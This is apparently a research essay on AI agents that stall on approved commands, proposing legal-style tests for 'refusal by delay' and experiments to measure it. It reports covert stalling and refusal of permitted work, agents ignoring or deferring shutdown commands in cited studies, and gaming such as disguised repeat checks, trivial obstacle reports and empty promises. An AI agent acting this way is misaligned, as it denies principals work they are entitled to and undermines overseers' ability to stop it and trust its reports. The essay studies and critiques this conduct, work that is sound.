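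An open refusal can still be unacceptable. Claude Opus 4.6 failed to carry out 17 of 24 approved actions under a prompt that told it not to delay, and users would have been right to complain even if it had explained itself each time. An agent that openly declines to move ordinary customer records has still disobeyed a legitimate command. But the company can at least see the refusal and decide how to respond within the first hour.

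## Proposed criteria and the objections to them

An open refusal needs no interpretation. When an agent stalls, someone has to decide whether it has refused, and two reviewers may read the same trace differently unless they have agreed on a test in advance. What follows is a proposal for such a test, not settled law. It borrows from rules that courts made for people, and it rests on five premises:

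1. Someone who gives an undated command wants the result while it is still useful.
2. An agent that has not produced the result by then has failed to comply, whatever the reason.
3. Failure alone does not show unwillingness.
4. What an agent did when it could have moved the job forward is evidence of whether it was willing to do the job.
5. A clear deadline rules out some innocent explanations, such as a misunderstanding about how soon the principal wanted the result.

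The first two premises lead to a test of non-compliance, and the other three lead to tests of refusal.

### When the criteria apply

For a delay to count as refusal, the agent must have understood the command. An administrative judge decided a similar point in *Scott B. Foster v. Department of the Interior*, a US federal employment case about purchases on a government credit card. The employee had been told to stop a subordinate from buying things without prior approval, and he argued that the instruction was unclear. The judge found that he had received and understood it, because his supervisor had sent it by email and reinforced it in conversation.

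A reviewer can read the text that an AI agent's model received. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) suggests a possible rule that an AI system "knows" any information someone gives it while it is running. That is a sensible default, but software can remove the information later, as the Claude Code bug did with the model's earlier reasoning. The reviewer should therefore check what the model could still read at the time in question.

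The command must also be in force. If the company tells the server agent at hour 5 to hold all changes, the hours until the company lifts the hold do not count toward the delay.

Finally, the agent must have the tools, access and permission the job requires. Time spent waiting for access it has requested does not count toward its delay, but time lost to a crash does, because the model and its harness count as one party.

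None of these conditions concerns whether the command was good. An agent can refuse an order it ought to refuse, and whether the refusal was justified is a separate question.

### Three routes

When the conditions hold, a reviewer can reach a finding by any of three routes:

- *Time.* The agent has failed to comply if it has not produced the result within a reasonable time, or if its delay has defeated a purpose that it knew about or could have discovered. Its motive does not matter.
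- *Conduct.* The agent has refused if it left available progress steps untaken and also did one of two things: it repeated steps that yielded nothing new, or next to nothing, or it broke assurances that it could have kept without help. The finding fails if a fault or missing information explains the pattern.
- *Notice.* If a fair notice reached the agent and expired with neither the result nor an obstacle that the principal could check, that is strong evidence of refusal.

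The time route gives the server agent 10 to 20 hours, but the purpose of the command can shorten this. If payroll needs the records at hour 9 and the agent can see the payroll schedule, the agent fails at hour 9. If only a manager knows about the payroll run, the company suffers the same loss, but the agent has not yet failed at that point.

The conduct route requires two signs because each has an innocent explanation on its own. An agent that leaves a copy unstarted for an hour may be doing something more useful, and one that repeats a check while it waits for an approval may have nothing else to do. Neither explanation applies to an agent that keeps repeating an old check when it could start copying.

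This route can lead to a finding of refusal before the reasonable time has run out, and the company can then give the job to someone else without waiting. But the finding is provisional, and the company should withdraw it if the agent delivers the records in time, because the agent has then complied. Similarly, a party to a contract can withdraw a repudiation by starting work.

Late delivery does not cancel an earlier refusal. In *Richard T. Gould v. National Archives and Records Administration* (1991), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that reviews US federal employment disputes, upheld the removal of an employee who had repeatedly refused to complete assignments. It left in place a finding that his "belated compliance" did not cancel his earlier insubordination. The decision is unpublished and sets no precedent, but the same reasoning can be applied to an agent's trace.

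Under the notice route, the agent must either do the job or give a reason that someone can test. The Social Security Administration similarly directed Richard Abrams, an administrative law judge who had trouble processing cases on time, to process lingering cases or justify his inability to do so. He did neither, and the Federal Circuit upheld his removal, according to *Social Security Administration v. Michael L. Levinson* (2023), a later decision by the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals.

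### The server job and nine hard cases

Unless otherwise noted, in each case below the agent had access from the start, the network worked, and a reasonable time was 10 to 20 hours.

| Case | Has it failed to comply? | Has it refused? |
|---|---|---|
| Server agent at hour 40, no notice yet | Yes, since hour 20 | Yes, unless a fault or missing information explains the repeated checks |
| Same agent at hour 50, after a fair notice that it met with old checks | Yes | Yes, on stronger evidence |
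| By hour 9, agent has promised three times to start copying and has repeated an old check each time | Not yet | Yes, unless it delivers in time |
| Agent copies 4% of the records an hour from hour 4, as fast as its tool allows | Yes, from hour 20 | No |
| Agent copies one record an hour when it could copy thousands | Yes, from hour 20 | Yes, unless a fault explains the pace |
| Agent always puts newer commands first | Yes, once a reasonable time has passed | Not on that evidence alone |
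| Agent serves two principals who want opposite things | Yes, towards the one whose valid command it leaves undone | Yes, openly if it tells that principal, by conduct if it hides behind repeated checks |
| Agent stalls an order to destroy evidence | Yes, once a reasonable time has passed | Yes, with good reason but by a bad method |
| Agent crashes at hour 6 and never restarts | Yes, from hour 20 | No |
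| Agent asked at once for a required approval and is still waiting | No | No |

The server agent meets both parts of the conduct route at hour 40, because it could have started copying after hour 4 and it ran 27 checks that found nothing new. The company still has to rule out faults such as lost reasoning or a copying tool that failed every time. Until then, the company can be sure that the agent did not comply, but it should treat the finding of refusal as provisional.

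*Slow but steady work.* At 4% an hour, the slow agent has copied 40% of the records by hour 14 and finishes at hour 29. It has failed to comply, because it is 9 hours over the upper limit, but anyone who looks at the new server can work out when it will finish, which is impossible with an agent that only runs checks. The slow agent should have sent the company this forecast in hour 5. If the company's own network caused the slow pace, the time limit moves later and the agent may have complied. If the agent knew of a faster and equally safe method and ignored it, its conduct looks worse.

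An agent that copies one record an hour is also technically making progress, but it would take about 57 years to copy 500,000 records. The conduct route includes the words "next to nothing" to cover this case. The phrase is vague, but without it an agent could avoid a finding of refusal by copying a single record after each check.

*Newer commands first.* Suppose the company sends the agent a two-hour job every two hours, and the agent always starts with the latest. It never starts transferring the customer records, although the company wanted every job it did instead. If the company told it to work in this order, the company caused the delay, and the agent's only mistake was failing to warn that the transfer would never start. If the agent chose the order, it caused the delay, but the conduct route still does not apply because the agent spent its time on useful work and broke no promise.

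Such backlogs can grow without anyone deciding to leave a job undone. The summary of *Abrams v. Soc. Sec. Admin* (Federal Circuit, 2012) describes a nationwide drive to move cases along, focused on those more than 900 days old. Abrams's managers had agreed to exchange some of his older cases for newer ones. A company could likewise give the waiting transfer to another agent, or send the first agent a notice and see whether it reorders its work. One can argue that the criteria are too lenient here, because the Australian landlord who would complete a lease only when convenient had repudiated the agreement. But that landlord had ignored months of requests from the tenant's solicitors, while the agent has received none.

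When an agent has two principals whose instructions conflict, the reviewer first has to decide which instruction prevails. Suppose the operations team tells the agent to move the records and the security team orders a hold. If security has the authority to impose a hold, the transfer command is not in force and the agent has not failed to comply. It should still tell operations about the hold, if it is free to do so, so that the two teams can settle the matter. If neither team outranks the other, the agent cannot satisfy both, and the finding has to name the team whose command it left undone, as it does for the client in the bank simulation.

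Suppose a manager orders the agent to delete records that a court has told the company to keep. The agent runs pointless checks until the manager gives up. It has refused, and it was right not to delete the records. As O'Keefe and colleagues explain, human agents have a duty to obey only lawful instructions. But having no duty to obey does not excuse the agent for pretending to comply. Anyone reviewing the case should record whether the agent refused separately from whether it was right not to obey. Otherwise, a developer who trains against refusals by conduct may teach the agent to delete evidence.

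### Whether refusal needs an intention

A US court once held that a government employee had not refused an order, even though she missed its deadline. Marie Phillips, a financial analyst at the General Services Administration, charged $1,761.68 in travel costs to a Diners Club card in 1986. The government reimbursed her, but she did not pay the card company. In November, she told her supervisor that she had paid the bill and would bring the cancelled check, but she did not bring it despite repeated requests. In January, she said the check was in a box at home, although she knew by then that the bill was unpaid. On February 20, 1987, the agency ordered her to produce proof of payment by March 2 or risk losing her job. She produced it on March 11.

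The agency removed Phillips for insubordination, but the Merit Systems Protection Board reduced the penalty to a 60-day suspension and a demotion. The Federal Circuit's *Phillips v. General Services Administration* (1989) reversed the reduced penalty as well. It defined insubordination as "a willful and intentional refusal" to obey an authorized order and found no such refusal. Phillips had let her fiancé manage her money, and he had told her that he had paid the bill. Shortly before the deadline she insisted on a meeting, where he gave his accountant the cash for it. The accountant then caught the flu and paid late.

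The court relied partly on Phillips's repeated promises to obey. Such promises would be a poor reason to clear an AI agent, which could go on making them forever. Her attempts to get the bill paid are a better reason. She started late, but she took a real progress step before the deadline, and someone else's illness stopped it from working in time. The case is a good argument for treating an expired notice as strong evidence rather than proof. It also shows why the notice route requires naming an obstacle that can be checked. If Phillips had told her supervisor that her fiancé controlled the money, the supervisor would have known what was wrong months earlier.

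Federal employers can also charge an employee with "failure to follow instructions", which, according to *Irma L. Nevarez v. Department of the Army*, requires only that the employee received proper instructions and did not follow them, intentionally or not. Phillips might well have lost on that charge. The two charges correspond closely to non-compliance and refusal, which suggests that refusal should require an intention. Ordinary usage suggests the same, since people do not usually say that someone refused by accident.

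It is hard to say what an intention would be in an AI agent. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, a survey of ways to use law in designing AI systems, warn that legal concepts such as intent do not apply straightforwardly to AI. If refusal requires a humanlike state of mind, reviewers may never be able to find one, and would then have to classify every case of stalling as mere delay.

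O'Keefe and colleagues are more optimistic. They suggest that an intention may consist largely of a plan or disposition to do what furthers an end and avoid what frustrates it, which an observer can look for in behaviour. Courts already infer people's intentions from outward evidence, and O'Keefe and colleagues propose inferring an agent's intentions from its instructions, training, written reasoning and, eventually, measurements of its internal workings. They also warn against clearing an agent because its written reasoning shows no wrongful intent, since the text may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

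American tort law, which they cite, also counts a result as intended if a person acts knowing that it is substantially certain to follow. If an agent knows that a typical copy has to start by hour 16 and still runs an old check past that hour, it intends the job to be late in this sense, even if it never wrote that it wanted to miss the limit.

When an AI's state of mind can't be established, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest asking what a reasonable person with the agent's information and abilities would have expected to happen. The test for repudiation is instead based on what a reasonable person in the *other* party's position would conclude. The two tests usually give the same result, but suppose a bug erases the server agent's memory of each check as soon as the check finishes. The company sees 30 checks in the log and reasonably concludes that the agent will never start copying. A person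 with only the agent's information would think each time that this was the first check, and would expect to start copying soon.

The company's view is enough to justify taking the job away but not to show refusal, because the agent lacked the information that would have made its conduct a refusal. The better rule therefore counts delay as refusal when the agent's conduct would show unwillingness to a reasonable observer who has the trace and knows what the agent knew. This rule requires no proof of a hidden intention, and it explains why the conduct route makes an exception for faults and missing information.

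This rule still has a drawback, because an agent may repeat checks merely out of habit, and this would count as refusal if the observer found no fault. O'Keefe and colleagues face a similar problem with crimes that require a guilty mind, and they suggest marking an AI's version with an asterisk to avoid confusion with the human offence. The phrase "refusal by conduct" can serve the same purpose here, since it describes what the agent did when it could have acted and leaves open what produced the behaviour.

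### Why borrow from the law at all

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares contracts with reward functions, which score an AI system's behaviour during training. Both leave things out, because nobody can foresee every situation and writing everything down takes too much work. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but neither side means it to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop.

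Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker who is paid for every box carried across a room. If a vase is in the way, the worker walks around it. The contract does not mention vases, but law and custom add an implied term that there is a penalty for breaking things. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks the vase over. They conclude that AI systems will need some way to consult norms outside their instructions, as people do.

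A reasonable time is an implied term of this kind. The company can give a one-line command because it expects the agent to work out roughly how long the job should take. Implied terms also protect the worker. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that nobody would expect the worker to finish after the employer has locked the door, and the condition about access protects the server agent in the same way.

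They do not want developers to build one community's norms into a machine. Whether breaking the vase is acceptable depends on whether the boxes contain urgent medical equipment and whether the vase is sacred to someone. Giving every job 20 hours would be a similar mistake. The useful part of contract law is its method of working out a time limit from the circumstances.

Kolt and colleagues describe three uses of law in AI design. Developers can have systems obey legal rules, have them interpret their instructions as lawyers interpret texts, or use legal structures as a blueprint for handling problems of trust and delegation. None of these uses requires the agent to have legal rights or duties. O'Keefe and colleagues go much further and would give AI agents legal duties without making them legal persons. Hernandez Delgado's *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) examines that idea critically,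 and more than forty scholars discussed law-following AI at a workshop in August 2025 (Institute for Law & AI, *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, 2026). The criteria do not depend on how this debate ends, because a company can apply them to a trace whether or not the agent has legal duties to it.

### An agent makes no bargain

Contract law binds people to promises they chose to make, usually in return for something. The server agent had no chance to negotiate, and it receives nothing for moving the records. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield themselves observe that people do not bargain with machines over rewards as they do with each other over contract terms.

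This objection is a good reason to leave out the parts of contract law that protect a bargain, such as the high bar for termination. It is weaker against the parts that the criteria use, which deal with interpreting how long someone has to act on a request with no deadline and judging whether three broken promises are evidence of a fourth. People face both questions with favours and family chores, where there is no contract.

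The objection also applies to agency law. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) defines agency as a relationship in which the agent "manifests assent or otherwise consents" to act for the principal. A model can write "I'll do that", but whether this counts as assent is as doubtful in agency law as in contract law.

### Whether agency or employment law fits better

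Agency law explains better than contract law why the agent should act at all, since a seller delivers because it promised to, whereas an agent acts because its principal told it to. The general rule that an agent must follow its principal's lawful instructions fits the server agent. However, O'Keefe and colleagues do not propose applying agency law wholesale to AI, and a duty to follow instructions does not establish how many hours an agent has when the instruction gives no deadline. Contract law has many more cases on that question.

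Employment law is even closer to how companies use AI agents. In notes on its jury instructions, the Colorado Judicial Branch distinguishes an employee, who must do the work the way the employer directs, from an independent contractor, whose physical activities the employer does not control. A company can tell its agent which checks to run and in what order, so in this respect the agent is more like an employee.

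Federal employment law also generally requires employees to obey a doubtful order first and challenge it afterwards. Exceptions cover orders that would break the law, put the employee in danger or cause irreparable harm. The Merit Systems Protection Board applied this rule in *Levinson* to another Social Security judge, who, among other things, had ignored repeated instructions to attend sensitivity training because he thought it unnecessary. The Board authorized his removal.

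Under this rule, a server agent that thought the transfer was unwise would copy the records and then object. That may be acceptable for a copy, which leaves the originals in place, but it would be dangerous for a deletion. Anthropic's preference for raising concerns before a task begins is safer for work that is hard to undo. Neither approach lets an agent act on its objection by quietly delaying.

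Employment cases are a worse guide to how much proof of refusal a company needs. Phillips stood to lose a 16-year career, which was a good reason to make the agency prove that the refusal was intentional. An AI agent loses nothing comparable when a company moves its job to another agent. It makes sense to take the duty to act from agency law, the time limit from contract law, and the separate labels for failure and refusal from employment law. A critic could object that this selects only the convenient rules, but each rule addresses a different question, and a company that rejects one can keep the others.

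### Courts decide remedies, not motives

A court that finds repudiation decides that the other party may stop waiting for performance, without deciding what anyone was thinking. A company can revoke its agent's mandate without such a finding, so it may not need one.

The finding still helps the company decide what to do next. If the agent crashed, the company can restart it and expect the job to finish. If the agent left the copy unstarted for 36 hours while it could have acted, a restart may produce another 36 hours of checks, and the company would do better to ask the agent what it objects to or use a different agent. The agent's conduct is good evidence for predicting its behaviour, which is what the company needs, but it is not enough for a developer who wants to remove the cause.

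Lawmakers also write rules with human limits in mind. Kolt and colleagues point out that lawmakers expect people to enforce most laws only part of the time, and that perfect enforcement can be harmful, as when a self-driving car keeps to the speed limit in a medical emergency. Monitoring software could likewise mark every unfinished job as failed one second after hour 20. A human manager who saw that 99% of the records had arrived would let the agent finish, and the software should check how much work remains before it takes the job away.

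### Whether penalties for delay teach haste

The most serious practical objection is that developers may turn the criteria into a training score, and that agents will then rush. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on economic research about workers whose employers can measure only some of their tasks. Paying teachers for test scores encourages them to neglect creative problem-solving, and paying mechanics per repair encourages them to recommend unnecessary ones. Employers can therefore do better by rewarding the measurable task less than they could, or not at all. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to self-driving cars, where a strong reward for speed may discourage cooperation with other drivers.

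Delay is easy to measure, and care is not. Suppose a developer deducts 1 point for every hour that a transfer takes. The server agent's three useful checks take 4 hours, so they cost 4 points. Suppose they also cut the risk of damaging the records from 5% to 1%. If the score ignores damage, the agent does best by skipping the checks. If the score deducts *D* points for damage, the checks pay only when

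0.04 × *D* > 4, so when *D* > 100.

The developer would have to set a large penalty for damage and also detect the damage, which may not come to light for weeks.

If the penalty started at hour 10, the agent would usually gain nothing by skipping the checks, because three checks and a typical copy take 8 hours in total. But it would also lose nothing by idling for 2 hours first, like the agents in the labour games that waited until the last moment. A developer could instead penalize only repeated checks that yield nothing new, so the first three would carry no penalty.

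Agents could game any such score. Kolt and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. An agent under pressure to avoid repeated checks could vary each check slightly so that it looks new. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider whether an AI's willingness to ask for human input could show that its goals match its user's. They warn that a simple count of requests would be easy to exploit, because the system could ask only when the answer would make little difference to its own goals. An agent could similarly respond to a notice by reporting a real but trivial obstacle, such as an expired password for a tool that the transfer does not use. The reviewer therefore has to check both that the obstacle exists and that it blocks the job.

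For these reasons, it is safer to use the criteria to guide people who review traces than to score agents during training. If an agent's third check finds a missing backup and its thirtieth finds nothing, a reviewer can see the difference, but a penalty on elapsed time applies equally to both.

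## Testing agents for refusal by delay

The closest published measurements of how often agents refuse by delay concern commands to stop work. Such a command takes effect immediately, so any further work on the task counts as delay.

### Experiments with commands to stop

In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (June 2026), Munirathinam asked agents to run a read-only health check on a live server and write a summary. After its first or second command, the agent received a message to stop at once and issue no more commands. The message appeared at the end of a command's output in half of the runs and in the conversation in the other half.

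Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, received the message in 40 runs and never stopped. They ran about 2.5 more commands on average, most of the remaining job. The agent mentioned the message in all 20 runs where it arrived in the conversation, typically after finishing the work, but in none of the 20 where it arrived in command output. When Munirathinam repeated the command-output version, GPT-4o-mini again stopped in none of 20 runs, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20. In a further test with simulated tools, six models stopped in 28 of 120 runs, and Gemini accounted for 20 of the 28.

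Munirathinam acknowledges that the agents may have been wrapping up. An agent that runs two final, harmless commands and then reports the halt differs from one that defies the halt, but the experiment counts both as failures to stop.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026) tested seven newer models on a much larger scale. The researchers cut off recordings of working agents at ten different points, inserted a shutdown request and recorded how a model responded. They used 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections and six wordings of the request, for a total of 63,000 tests across the seven models. The model could stop, defer the shutdown, reject it or first check the request's digital signature.

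| Source of the recordings | Responses that did not comply | Share of those that said the work was nearly finished | Share of those that gave no reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 0.8% | 14.4% | 52.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) | 3.6% | 5.4% | 23.9% |
| SWE-chat (real developers' sessions) | 1.4% | 8.0% | 9.1% |

Agents rarely justified a delay by saying that the work was nearly finished. On SWE-bench, they did so in about 24 of 21,000 responses. In one of them, the model Kimi K3 confirmed that the request was genuine and then deferred it because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". Another model classified the reasons by reading what the agents wrote, so the figures show the agents' stated reasons, which may not be what caused their behaviour.

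Compliance again depended on the model. Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply in 11.7% of its Terminal-Bench responses, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5 failed in at most 0.3% of responses in every collection. In smaller runs without the signature check, Qwen's failure rate on Terminal-Bench rose to 47.5% and Fable's rose from 0% to 23.0%. Across all runs without the check, 77% of the non-compliant responses neither stopped nor registered a deferral or rejection.

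### Why these results do not measure stalling

An agent fails both experiments by working too much, whereas an agent that stalls does too little. A model with a strong tendency to finish its task might ignore a halt but also move the customer records promptly. Another might stop as soon as anyone asks but never start a transfer it could put off. A low score on a shutdown test is therefore poor evidence about stalling, and models that resist shutdown more might even stall less.

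The tests also don't address how much time an agent should have. Running one more command after a halt is a violation, but running one more check in the second hour of a job with no deadline may be good practice. *ShutdownMod* can't show how long a deferral would last, because on the two benchmarks a model gives only one response, or two if it checks the signature, and the software never runs the commands the model proposes. An agent that asked for a minute to save its work could get the same label as one that would have continued all night.

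Munirathinam also wrote a program that ended the session as soon as the halt message appeared. It worked in all 120 runs, but no similar program could make an agent start a transfer.

In a test of delay, the notice should arrive in the conversation, since agents in the experiments overlooked messages in command output. The agent should also be able to verify who sent the notice, because ignoring it for looking fake isn't evidence that the agent dislikes the job. On Terminal-Bench, agents called the shutdown request suspicious in 38.6% of the non-compliant responses.

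### Matched tasks

To find out whether an agent delays because it dislikes a result, researchers need two tasks that require the same work and differ only in its purpose. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) came close to this in an exploratory experiment in *Value Leakage*. They told models to send money with a tool that always returned an error, and counted the attempts before each model gave up. Only the recipient changed, and all the models made more attempts for some recipients than for others. That experiment measured persistence at an impossible task, whereas a test of stalling needs a task that the agent can do.

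Researchers can test for refusal by delay with two versions of the server job. In the neutral version, the company wants the records on the new server for its monthly billing. In the disliked version, it wants them there for an online casino's lawful marketing campaign. Both versions state that the legal team has approved the use, because otherwise the casino version would give the agent a good reason to check whether customers had consented. The records, tools, model and settings are identical, and the researchers assign the versions at random.

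They also vary three other conditions:

| Condition | Versions | What the comparison can show |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Hour 10, or none | Whether the agent delays only when it has no date |
| Obstacle | New server rejects every write, or accepts them | Whether graders mistake a blocked agent for an unwilling one |
| Notice | Sent at hour 10 and expiring at hour 20, or none | Whether the agent acts when the company presses it |

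The notice goes only to unfinished runs and expires at hour 20, the upper limit of a reasonable time for this job. With two purposes, the design has 16 combinations, so a hundred runs of each could take up to 32,000 hours of agent time. A job that took 4 minutes instead of 4 hours would cut the total to about 530 hours, but would give the agent less opportunity to stall and would need a separate estimate of a reasonable time.

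The researchers must also establish that the model dislikes the casino version, meaning only that it usually picks something else when it has a choice. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models choose between tasks and then perform the one they chose, and found an aversion to tedious work. Tedium would not suit this test, because a tedious task and an interesting one require different work. *Social Priors* (2026) is more suitable because it presents the same task in several frames that differ only in who benefits. It also offers each pair in both orders, in case a model tends to pick whichever option comes first. The researchers could offer both versions of the server job this way and continue only if the model picked the billing version in, say, 90% of trials.

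Passing this check does not mean that the dislike will affect the work. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first measured which outcomes seven models preferred. They then gave each model pairs of identical writing tasks, promising that a sponsor would fund a preferred outcome if one text won a competition and a less preferred outcome if the other did. Judges who could not see the promises chose the text with the preferred outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. But texts written with the promise of an outcome that most people would call harmful won only 40.5% of the time against texts with no promise attached.

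The casino campaign is a compromise between an outcome too mild to matter and one that the agent ought to refuse. An agent that does not delay the campaign may still dislike it. If the purpose were openly harmful, the agent might be right to withhold its help, and a delay would show only that it chose a bad way to do so.

Zhou and Ackerman also included a condition they expected to have an effect. When they urged the model to do its best, its text won 76.8% of the time, so the judges could detect a real difference in effort. A test of delay needs a similar control. Researchers could instruct some agents to stall without admitting it, and see how many the measures detect.

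### What to measure

*Time to the first progress step* is easy to record, but an agent can score well on it and still delay the task. The server agent's first check was useful, so it would score well even while moving nothing for 40 hours. The researchers should also record when the first batch of records arrives and the longest period in which the agent could have taken a progress step but didn't.

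*Completion over time* is the share of runs that have finished by each hour. Statisticians call a run censored if it is cut off before it finishes, perhaps because a data centre loses power. A run cut off after 5 hours shows only that the job needed more than 5 hours. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) records each run as the smaller of the number of steps needed to succeed and the step at which the budget ran out.

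The Kaplan–Meier method uses that partial information. Suppose 3 of 10 runs finish at hour 4, a power cut ends 2 others at hour 5, and 2 more finish at hour 8. Counting the power cuts as failures gives a completion rate of 5 in 10, or 50%. The Kaplan–Meier method multiplies the shares still unfinished at each stage. After hour 4, 7 in 10 are unfinished. At hour 8, 5 runs are still under observation and 3 of them remain unfinished, so the unfinished share is

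7/10 × 3/5 = 0.42,

and the estimated completion rate is 58%. This assumes that the runs lost to the power cut would have gone like the others. The assumption fails if someone ended them *because* they were stalling.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies this method to agents that reach a limit of 20 steps. *PhAIL* (2026), a benchmark for robots, treats a timeout as censored because the robot was still working, but counts an item lost outside the workspace as a job that will never finish. An agent that deleted the only copy of the records would also count as never finishing.

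Open refusals also need their own category. If 20 of 100 agents decline in the first minute and the other 80 finish, treating the refusals as censored gives an estimated completion rate of 100% instead of the correct 80%, because this assumes the 20 would have finished too. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes an estimator that handles both competing endings and cut-off runs, but notes that evaluations seldom record the data it needs.

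Agents can also appear to slow down on a completion curve when none of them does. Suppose half of the databases are small, and half of their unfinished transfers finish each hour. The others are large, and a tenth of their unfinished transfers finish each hour. In the first hour, 30% of all transfers finish. In the fifth hour, only about 13% of the remaining transfers finish, because most of the small databases are already done. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) warns against reading such a curve as a description of any single task. The neutral and disliked versions should therefore use the same databases.

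*The share of steps that yield new information* is 10% (3 of 30) for the server agent. This measure means little without the completion times, because an agent that ran only the three useful checks and then did nothing would score 100%.

*Promises kept* should include only promises that the agent could have kept. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) distinguish empty promises from "unanchored" ones. A promise is empty if nothing in the agent's tools or software could carry it out. It is unanchored if a suitable tool exists but the agent does not call it in the same turn. In tests with 293 requests such as "remind me tomorrow", four small open-weight models failed in 45.9% of responses when they had no tools and no description of their limits, mostly by making promises like these or by claiming to have done something they had not. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4%.

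If an agent could keep its promise, the researchers have to follow the trace to the promised time. An agent that says it will start copying at noon may do so without having scheduled anything, if it is running then.

*Response to notice* records whether the agent finishes the task, reports an obstacle that proves real, declines openly, or does none of these before the notice expires.

### A numerical example

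The following results are invented. They come from runs with no deadline and no planned obstacle, in which the company sends a notice at hour 10. By then, 90 of 100 neutral runs and 60 of 100 disliked runs have finished. The gap is 30 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance from one repetition to another, is

√(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 100 + 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.057.

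Multiplying this by 1.96 gives a margin of about 11 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 19 to 41.

Because the researchers assigned the purposes at random, this gap supports the claim that the casino purpose slowed this model on this job. It doesn't show that 40 agents refused, because ten neutral runs were also unfinished and all 40 casino runs still had time left. The gap also doesn't show how the purpose slowed the agents. If they spent the extra hours on checks that found real problems, they were being careful, so the researchers have to look at what the agents' steps produced.

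The interval assumes that the 100 runs of each version are independent. Ten databases with ten runs each would provide less information than a hundred databases with one run each. Biyani and colleagues dealt with this by resampling whole tasks and keeping all the responses to a task together, which usually gives a wider interval. A general claim about dislike would also need many pairs of purposes, because with only one pair the model might be reacting to the word "casino".

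After the notice, 25 of the 40 unfinished disliked runs finish, 10 show a real obstacle and 5 do neither.

The 25 runs that finish by hour 20 have complied. This shows that the agents could do the job, but not that the notice caused them to do it, since some may already have been copying at hour 10. The runs without a notice provide the comparison. Suppose 40 disliked runs in that group were also unfinished at hour 10, and 12 of them finished by hour 20. The completion rate is then 62.5% with the notice and 30% without it, a difference of about 33 points (95% confidence interval about 12 to 53). The notice probably caused some agents to finish, but how many is very uncertain.

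The 10 runs with a real obstacle are not refusals. The obstacles were unplanned, such as a dropped network connection, and the researchers must confirm that the agent did not cause them. Suppose that 7 of the 10 unfinished neutral runs also had real obstacles. Excluding all the runs with real obstacles leaves 30 unfinished disliked runs and 3 unfinished neutral ones, so obstacles explain only about 3 points of the 30-point difference.

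The 5 runs that neither finish nor show an obstacle are the strongest candidates for refusal by delay. If the researchers can rule out a lost notice, a crash and an open refusal in all 5, the estimated rate in the disliked version is 5%, with an interval of about 2% to 11%.

That still does not show that dislike caused the refusals. If 1 of the 100 neutral runs also did neither, the difference is 4 percentage points and its confidence interval includes zero. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 5% and 1% would require roughly 280 runs of each version. A study with 100 runs per version can therefore show that dislike slows an agent but still be too small to show that it makes refusal more common.

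The deadline condition tests whether the agent delays disliked work more when it has no deadline. Suppose that with a deadline of hour 10, 95 neutral and 90 disliked runs finish on time. The gap falls from 30 points to 5, a drop of 25 points with an interval of about 12 to 38. This pattern would be expected from an agent that puts off unwelcome work when it can do so without openly missing a deadline. It could also arise if the agent assumed that marketing was less urgent than billing. To rule that out, both versions could state that the company needs the records equally soon, without giving a date.

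### Agreement between graders

Researchers usually measure agreement between graders with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) gives the formula

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ),

where Pₒ is the observed share of agreement and Pₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. Suppose two graders each call 5 of 100 runs refusals but agree on only 3 of them. They agree on 96 runs in total. Because refusals are rare, they would agree on about 90.5 by chance, so kappa is 0.58. If they agreed on only 1 refusal, they would still agree on 92% of the runs, but kappa would fall to 0.16. A study that reported only the percentage of agreement would hide this problem.

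People can judge whole runs fairly consistently. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three people judged whether agents had succeeded in 100 runs, with an average kappa of 0.78. Single steps are harder to judge. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), a person and a model labeled 56 steps, and their agreement on labels such as planning and retrieval ranged from 0.11 to 0.43. Measuring the share of steps that yield new information depends on labels like these. Software can make that measurement more reliable by marking a check as repeated if the agent ran the same command, got the same result and changed nothing in between. People then need to judge only the unclear cases.

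The wording of the question given to graders also matters. In *CONSCIENTIA* (2026), three model judges agreed much more on whether an agent moved efficiently towards its goal than on how susceptible it was to manipulation. Graders of delay should likewise record observable facts, such as whether the agent could write to the server and whether it tried. A fixed rule can then turn their answers into a finding.

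Simple software rules can also give wrong results. Munirathinam at first searched the agents' final messages for the word "recuse" to see which had noticed the halt. Runs without a halt exposed an error in this method. The test account was called "recuse-demo", so the search counted an agent that had received no halt and had only listed the server's processes.

Graders should not know which version of the task they are reading, because they may expect stalling in the casino version. The researchers can replace the task's purpose with a neutral phrase wherever it appears in the trace.

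### False alarms on blocked runs

The obstacle condition measures how often the criteria produce false alarms, where a grader calls a delay a refusal even though the agent was willing but unable to do the job. In these runs, the new server rejects every write. A willing agent should try to copy a batch, see the error and report it.

An agent in this condition may also repeat its checks without ever trying to copy. It could not have finished, but it did not know that, and a test copy would have been a progress step because it would have revealed the problem. Researchers should not count these runs as false alarms, because that would excuse agents for obstacles they never discovered.

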